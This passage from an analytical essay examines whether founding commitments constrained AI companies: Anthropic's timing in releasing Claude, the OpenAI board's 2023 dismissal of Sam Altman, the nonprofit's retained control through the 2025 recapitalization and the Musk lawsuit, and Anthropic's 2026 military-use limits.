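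After OpenAI released ChatGPT, withholding Claude could no longer prevent a race from starting. A lab that had waited for that reason would now release its model, and so would a lab that cared only about sales and wanted to avoid falling further behind. Claude's release in March 2023 is about equally likely under either explanation, so it is little evidence for one over the other. Google's release of Bard is more informative, because a competitor's release gives a lab worried about harmful answers no reason to release its own model.

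Anthropic's timing is also consistent with the company not being ready to launch. Fortune quotes Amodei as saying that when the founders started Anthropic, they "didn't have any idea about how we would make money, or when". A company without a business plan may keep a model unreleased because it has no product to sell. After ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic took about three months to begin a public launch. If Anthropic had held Claude back only for fear of starting a race, it could have released it in December. It may have spent those months on further safety testing, but it may also have been building a service.

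Records from the autumn of 2022 could help to separate these explanations. If Anthropic already had a working service and enough computing power to run it, an email showing that Amodei rejected a manager's proposal to launch because it would start a race would be nearly conclusive evidence that this concern held Claude back. Plans from the same months that listed unfinished engineering work and scheduled a launch for early 2023 would suggest instead that Claude wasn't ready. No such record seems to be public.

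The company's early statements offer only weak support. In May 2021, Anthropic said its goal was to make fundamental research advances that would let it build more capable and reliable systems, and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people" (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). Putting research before deployment is consistent with keeping Claude for safety research. But the goal does not mention races, and almost any release date would have satisfied it. *Core views on AI safety* is much closer to the events than Amodei's interviews, but Anthropic published it more than three months after ChatGPT's release, when it already knew the outcome.

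Anthropic's founders probably delayed Claude partly because they were worried about a race. The 2023 account and the later ones are consistent, and a young company that needed money had an obvious reason to show investors and customers what it had built. The case that a founding commitment caused the delay is much weaker. No document from before the decision committed Anthropic to waiting for a competitor, and the people who decided had founded the company a year earlier, so their convictions alone can explain the choice.

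### Not accelerating competition as a reason to wait

Even if Anthropic followed it sincerely, a policy of not going first is a limited form of restraint, because it leaves the timing to whichever capable competitor is least cautious. It may also delay public scrutiny. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT's release alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, so an earlier release might have started both the race and the debate about regulation sooner.

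The policy also conflicted with another of Anthropic's aims. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that it needed to study the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only in them and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that this research might speed up "the deployment of dangerous technologies", but also that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on outdated systems. Keeping Claude private for a while let Anthropic study a powerful model without advertising it. But the company would need more and more money to train later models, and selling access to them was one of the main ways to get it. Some critics told Perrigo that building frontier models adds to the competitive pressure anyway.

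Anthropic's condition for ending the delay was also vague. It wrote in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed, but didn't say how small the gap had to be or who had measured it. If Claude was still ahead, its release could have pushed competitors to go faster, which Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

A model clearly ahead of its competitors would test the aim of not starting a race better than the first Claude did. Anthropic had one in March 2024, when it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Amodei could reply that the race had already begun, but that would mean the aim had stopped restricting Anthropic's releases in November 2022. By 2024 he was arguing for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would compete at the frontier and use its Responsible Scaling Policy to press other companies to adopt similar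 safeguards.

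## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, 2023

Managers at Google and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to hold their chatbots back, but OpenAI's managers answered to a nonprofit board that could overrule or dismiss them. On Friday 17 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, four of the board's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats. The directors invoked OpenAI's mission when they announced the dismissal, but most of the evidence about their reasons concerns Altman's honesty.

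### Who could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI was then a chain of companies with a nonprofit at the top. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, which controlled the for-profit business. Employees and investors held stakes further down the chain. In 2023, Microsoft had added $10 billion to its original investment in return for a capped share of future profits. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School notes, so it could not vote on who ran the business.

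When OpenAI set up the for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the influence of financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. ProMarket points out that OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as having no equity in the for-profit business, so a close friend of Altman's could still count as an independent director.

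David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about nonprofit directors' duties at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission. He said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that they oversee its managers and may fire a chief executive who is not advancing that mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was uncontroversial.

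OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or any warning. The board had nine directors early in 2023, but three left that year. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority was now four votes, so the outsiders could remove Altman if Sutskever joined them.

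Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board's membership changed while he waited, but its mission and powers did not. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him, and a forum user posted parts of the record as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

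### From 17 to 21 November

Altman learned of the decision on a video call a few minutes before he lost his job. OpenAI (2023) then announced that the board had completed a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered its "ability to exercise its responsibilities". The board gave no example of anything he had concealed. The directors added that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and that they remained committed to that mission.

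Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, along with several senior researchers.

The directors seem to have expected little resistance. Sutskever testified that he had not thought employees would "feel strongly either way". But Altman's supporters had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Thrive, Microsoft and other investors reportedly pressed for Altman's return. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

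That weekend the board also talked to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever recalled Toner telling the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but he did not know which side had approached the other. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled Anthropic expressing "excitement". Sutskever said Anthropic also raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended almost at once.

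Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner disputed this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with his memory of the other directors' views. According to press reports at the time, Dario Amodei simply turned the board down. In all three versions, the two companies spoke and nothing came of it.

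On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who wanted to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. The employees could follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

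The board agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman alongside the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

### What the directors held against Altman

In a 2024 podcast, Toner gave her reasons for removing Altman. She, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati also testified in Musk's lawsuit, which he lost. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. She attributed the removal to a "pattern of behavior" involving his "honesty and candor" rather than to any single act.

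Toner's most striking example was the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors learned about on social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She was not surprised, because she was used to managers not informing the board. On the podcast, she also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

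McCauley said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events". She said that he resisted oversight and lied, that senior managers had complained about him, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that she believed others in the company had picked up the habit of lying.

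Shivon Zilis, who left the board before the dismissal, also had doubts. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that one concerned a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men disclosed the interest and did not vote, but Zilis thought the deal came "super out of left field". She is a useful witness because she took no part in the dismissal and considered Altman a friend, although she also has four children with Musk.

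The most important record is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors before the dismissal. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". The memo is better evidence of Sutskever's motives than anything the board announced, because he wrote it for colleagues who had to make a decision.

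The parts of the memo discussed in the deposition are mostly about management, but one section concerns safety. It deals with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, needed review by the DSB, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on this question. The alleged lie could have let the model skip a safety check.

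Much of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why, he said it "didn't occur to" him. In 2025 he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in matters like this.

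Murati later supported the general complaint under oath, saying that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony makes the memo more credible but doesn't independently confirm it, because she was its main source. Altman called himself honest and trustworthy and attributed the board's complaints to "misunderstandings". He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

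### WilmerHale's review

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board had led to the dismissal. It also found that worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure had not prompted the decision, and neither had the speed of its research, the state of its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

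WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for him to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's "broad discretion", even though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

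WilmerHale is the only investigator known to have examined so much of the evidence, but its findings should be treated with caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI released only a summary, and The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees had expected a written report and never got one. Still, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement, which said Altman had not been candid, had given the board's reasons accurately. An investigation meant only to clear him is unlikely to have reached that conclusion.

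WilmerHale's findings are strong evidence against the popular theory linking Altman's dismissal to Q*, a research project that some employees considered a dangerous breakthrough. Press reports made that link days after the dismissal. Toner's account of a long pattern with no single trigger does not fit the theory either.

### Whether the mission was the reason

WilmerHale's finding about safety does not completely rule out the mission as a motive. A director might have no objection to any particular product and still think that a nonprofit cannot oversee the development of AGI if its chief executive misleads it. The board hinted at this when it complained in its announcement that Altman had hindered its work. McCauley was more direct at the trial. She said that when she joined the board, she believed OpenAI was structured to resist pressure from investors. By 2023, she said, there were growing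 doubts about whether the directors were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business, just as the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher".

Sutskever made a similar connection, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Schizer went further when Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His argument is persuasive if those facts are right, but they were uncertain, as Sutskever himself was unsure about the review.

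Any board needs an honest chief executive, so the directors' concern about Altman's honesty does not by itself show that OpenAI's mission led them to remove him. The directors of a supermarket chain would also object to learning about a major product launch from social media. McCauley and Sutskever testified more than two years after the removal, in a case about OpenAI's mission, when they had a strong reason to present an embarrassing failure as a matter of principle.

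The directors may have had personal motives too. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. That same month, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. If Toner knew about this, she had reason to fear that the outside directors would soon lose their chance to act. She might have wanted to protect her seat or the board's independence, and these motives are hard to separate.

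The directors' choice of Shear doesn't settle whether they acted out of concern for safety. Two months earlier he had publicly favoured slowing AI development, which would have suited a board worried about safety. But once appointed, he said he wanted to keep commercialising OpenAI's technology and that the board supported this. He also denied that disagreements had led to Altman's dismissal. The directors don't seem to have cancelled or delayed any product during those five days.

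On the available evidence, the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him, and the mission probably made that distrust seem more serious. Notes of their private discussions from early November could show whether they thought his conduct endangered the mission or simply could no longer work with him, but no such notes appear to be public.

But the mission could have changed the outcome even if it wasn't the directors' reason for removing Altman. Within days, OpenAI's largest investors were trying to get him back. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company with those investors on its board, the board would almost certainly have kept him, perhaps after a discreet investigation. Altman lost his job because OpenAI's founders had promised to put a mission ahead of investors and had given a nonprofit board the power to keep that promise.

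By the strict counterfactual standard, a founding commitment did constrain OpenAI for a few days. It gave power to people whom investors could not outvote, and who could use it for good reasons, bad reasons or reasons unrelated to the mission. The dismissal is therefore good evidence that a nonprofit board can act against investors' wishes, but much weaker evidence that such a board would stop a dangerous project.

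### Why the board gave in

The directors controlled OpenAI's legal entities, but they could not make employees stay. OpenAI was valuable mainly because of its researchers and engineers, and Microsoft, which had the money and computers to employ them, had already hired their leaders. If most employees had left, the nonprofit would still have had full authority over the company, but the company could have done very little. Investors could not vote the directors out, but the threat of these departures made a vote unnecessary.

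The pending share sale helps explain why nearly everyone signed the letter, but many employees presumably also admired Altman, and the board gave them little reason to think he deserved to go. Sutskever said the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. At the trial he also complained that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

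The board also failed to secure the commitment of Mira Murati, whom it was relying on to run the company. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that she discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision to remove him. If she had publicly explained the screenshots she had given Sutskever, more employees might have understood the decision, though they might still have rejected it.

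Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer has some basis in OpenAI's founding documents. The mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, which does not require OpenAI to survive. In 2019 the company also said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a dangerous race, even if that reduced investors' returns. A merger with Anthropic might have met that description, though there is no public evidence that any director cited the statement.

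The best objection to Toner's position is that destroying OpenAI would not have ended its work, because most of the employees would probably have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule the managers. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting the company collapse would serve the mission, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. Directors equally loyal to the mission could therefore disagree about whether to give in.

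Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats over the decision. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 but kept a stake that he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according to CTech. Altman regained his job in less than a week and his board seat in less than four months. Microsoft's share price fell after the dismissal, but the company gained influence over who would govern OpenAI next. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. He described this as making suggestions, but before the crisis Microsoft had no formal say in the board's membership.

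The new board responded to some of its predecessors' complaints. In March 2024 it set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created a committee to look after the mission. It also elected three new directors and returned Altman to the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The board could still legally dismiss Altman, but its members now knew that almost all the staff had once threatened to leave with him.

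## The OpenAI nonprofit keeps formal control, 2024 to 2026

The nonprofit kept its power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive through the crisis of November 2023, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give that power up. The nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding in the business but no longer controlled it. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Because OpenAI had published its intentions, there is less need to guess what it would have done without its commitment than in most of the earlier cases.

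### The plan to separate the business

OpenAI (2024) set out the plan in a post on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers and would hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

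OpenAI's argument was mostly about money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 it thought it needed far more, and it said that investors putting in that much "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. But OpenAI had designed the structure in 2019 partly to keep those interests out of the board's decisions.

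Meyer (2025) reports in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that investors, shaken by Altman's dismissal, also told him they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to endanger their investment. The old board's use of its power in 2023 probably encouraged the attempt to abolish that power.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, saw "red flags" in the proposal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the business free to become a "normal company". A charity may do a lot of good by funding medical research, but that doesn't give it the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

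### Why a charity can't simply change its mind

An ordinary company can change its line of business if its directors and stockholders agree, but a charity has less freedom because the law ties its assets to its stated purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate commits the nonprofit to charitable purposes, and control of the business was probably its most valuable asset. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, argued that a nonprofit can change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. OpenAI could reply that it was keeping its purpose and changing only the means, since the new corporation would have the same mission. The dispute was therefore about whether nonprofit control was part of the founding commitment or just one way of carrying it out.

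State attorneys general enforce these rules. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those that nonprofits from other states hold in California. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so it had to satisfy both attorneys general. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, when OpenAI's plans were known only from news reports.

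The officials could object to the price as well as the purpose. Buyers normally pay extra for control of a company, so the nonprofit could expect compensation for losing it. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated this premium at $30 billion or more, according to The Markup (2025). In February 2025 Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI refused, but Meyer pointed out that the attorneys general could use the bid as a benchmark if the nonprofit received less. OpenAI might have met the objection to the price by giving the nonprofit more shares, but that would not have answered the complaint that it was abandoning its purpose.

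Musk was also suing OpenAI, and in March 2025 the federal judge in his case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the conversion before trial. Musk claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money on condition that it be used for a particular charitable purpose. The judge called his chances of proving this "a toss-up" and offered a quick trial. She also said that if the conversion put the charitable aims in OpenAI's certificate at risk, blocking it would benefit the public. Dorff noted that directors who went ahead with a conversion that a court later ruled illegal could be personally liable.

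### The reversal of 5 May 2025

In a letter that spring, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that OpenAI had not explained how restructuring would advance its founding purpose, as ProMarket (2025) reported. A group of former employees also petitioned both officials in April, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman and board chairman Bret Taylor credited "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not now that there were many.

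OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible, because companies rarely like to admit that officials influenced a major decision. Jennings's office gave a similar account, though she had an interest in taking the credit. It wrote that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. No record of the talks is public, so it is unclear whether either official threatened to sue or OpenAI just thought they might. But they had a say only because OpenAI's founders had made it a charity, whereas no official could have stopped Google from deleting its list of excluded applications three months earlier.

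Other pressures offer little alternative explanation, because Musk's lawsuit, the open letter and the employees' petition all appealed to the same founding purpose. The managers' own convictions might explain Anthropic's delay of Claude, but they can't explain this result, because OpenAI's managers had wanted to end the nonprofit's control. By the strict counterfactual standard, the founding commitment very probably constrained OpenAI. It preserved the nonprofit's legal control of the business, though it could not ensure that anyone would use that control.

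The constraint could have cost OpenAI investment. In his letter to employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and OpenAI had said publicly that investors wanted a conventional structure. The largest known sum at risk was the Japanese group SoftBank's promised investment of up to $30 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports that within two days of the reversal, Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment.

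So OpenAI seems to have lost much less than it risked. Perhaps investors cared more about removing the caps than about who appointed the directors. They may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that no board would dare to dismiss Altman again, and that nonprofit control would therefore make little difference.

### Who gained from the recapitalization

OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a restructuring of its ownership, on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chairman committed the foundation to spending $25 billion, initially on health and on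 protecting society from the risks of AI.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first.

Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The 2019 arrangement capped investors' profits and entitled the nonprofit to the rest. The foundation now owns a fixed number of shares and a warrant for more if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI becomes a very successful software company, the foundation may well be richer than under the old terms, because investors might never have reached their caps. But if AGI made OpenAI vastly more valuable than any existing company,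 the old terms would have given the nonprofit most of the profits. OpenAI describes the extra shares under the warrant only as "significant", so it is hard to say how much of those potential profits the foundation gave up.

OpenAI therefore kept its promise of nonprofit control but replaced its promise about profits, and the attorneys general accepted this. One of Jennings's stated aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

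### The attorneys general's conditions

The two officials agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, contains the more detailed version.

The foundation owns only 26% of the company, but it holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. The foundation has more power than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because the trust shares the choice of directors with stockholders.

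The conditions also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, without balancing it against stockholders' financial interests. A director could not legally cite a $1 billion cost of delay as a reason to release a risky model. However, the memorandum does not define a safety issue, so a director could still describe a disputed launch as a commercial matter.

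The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, remains part of the foundation. It can stop a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

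California also required OpenAI to:

- give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in its Class N rights, or a move out of the state;
- publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year;
- make a committee of the foundation's directors available to the attorney general twice a year, and senior managers available every quarter.

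A notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The reporting rule is stricter than Delaware's default for public benefit corporations. Disputes about the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, so the conditions have more force than a voluntary pledge.

The conditions have some gaps. The foundation's directors can give up the Class N stock, although that would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. A future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

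The OpenAI Charter gained a little legal support too. The memorandum requires the company to publish it, which may be why the Charter was still on OpenAI's website after it issued new principles in 2026. Delaware's version also requires the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But California's notice rule doesn't mention changes to the Charter, and it seems doubtful that either official could force OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival.

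### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk wanted a court to reverse the restructuring completely. He said he had given OpenAI $38 million on condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached that trust and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI replied that his donations were too vague to create a trust, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

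In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the evidence, though unclear, was strong enough for a trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she cited a private note from November 2017 in which Brockman did not want to say he was committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he presumably meant a public benefit corporation.) Two months before he wrote the note, Shivon Zilis had told Musk that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure.

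The note, a kind of private record usually missing from these cases, suggests that Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was unsure about the nonprofit within two years of its creation. It doesn't prove that he deceived anyone, since he might have been trying to avoid a promise he could not keep. If he was unsure, the legal form bound OpenAI in 2025 more firmly than the founders' convictions would have.

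The trial began on 27 April, and on 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim about the trust and two to bring the one for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before then. Musk said he had not realised what was happening until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal.

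The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The jurors had stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk was right that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", but his added claim that the defendants had stolen a charity went well beyond the verdict.

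The court came closest to discussing the promises themselves in its preliminary rulings. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could try to enforce conditions on his gift even though he had donated through an intermediary. She wrote that ruling against him on this point would have made many charitable trusts harder to enforce. Her ruling helps donors who want to enforce a nonprofit's promises, provided they sue in time. She also kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial, so the verdict has no bearing on whether OpenAI has been careful enough.

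Musk promised to appeal, but his antitrust claims were still undecided, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. He therefore asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account that follows the case into August 2026, reports that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not yet filed an appeal. She had appointed another judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the remaining claims. xAI did file an appeal, but it concerns trade secrets and is unrelated to OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

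### Control on paper and in practice

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. One counterexample is that the board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it soon reversed the decision. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo was still on the board at the recapitalization.

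A better objection is that largely the same people run both bodies. The foundation had eight directors when the deal closed, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board, which would still leave six of the eight on both. If the foundation considered overruling the company, most of its directors would be reviewing a decision they had already made or allowed. Experts quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a CalMatters report in San Jose Inside, thought there were numerous ways the company could end up in charge.

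OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It can also point out that directors have separate legal duties in each role. The two roles do not conflict on safety, because the company's directors must also put the mission first on those questions. On other questions, such as prices or military contracts, a director may weigh profits on the company's board but is supposed to consider only the mission on the nonprofit's, which would be difficult even for a conscientious person.

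Separate boards would not remove every conflict of interest. The foundation pays for its charitable work with its stake in OpenAI, which makes up most of its wealth, so a decision that halved the company's value would also halve the value of that stake. OpenAI presents this dependence as an advantage, since the foundation can do more good as the company grows. But it also gives even independent directors a reason to hesitate before stopping a profitable product.

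The attorneys general say they can enforce the duties. Not For Private Gain quotes Bonta as promising to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". They are well placed to stop another attempt to remove the nonprofit, because OpenAI must warn them and a change in share rights is easy to identify. Policing a decision about a model would be harder, because they would depend heavily on what OpenAI told them, and the memorandum requires the foundation to pay for outside experts only when California reviews major corporate transactions.

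The critics are probably right that this board is unlikely to challenge management often, but a future board would have the same powers and might be more willing to use them. The strongest evidence of real control would be a case where OpenAI's managers wanted to release a model and the foundation or its safety committee refused. The models OpenAI held back in 2026 are the natural place to look for one, if records show who made the decision.

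## Anthropic refuses to drop two military use limits, 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on military use, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to shut the company out of government work. The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, wanted the company's limits removed, and Anthropic had already given up most of them. Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep the limits, whereas state attorneys general could hold OpenAI to its nonprofit structure.

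### The limits before the dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Much of what is known about the terms comes from Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

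The two limits may have begun as part of broader restrictions rather than as separate clauses. In a declaration quoted in the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. Anthropic seems to have narrowed these to two specific exceptions only after the Pentagon asked it to remove them all.

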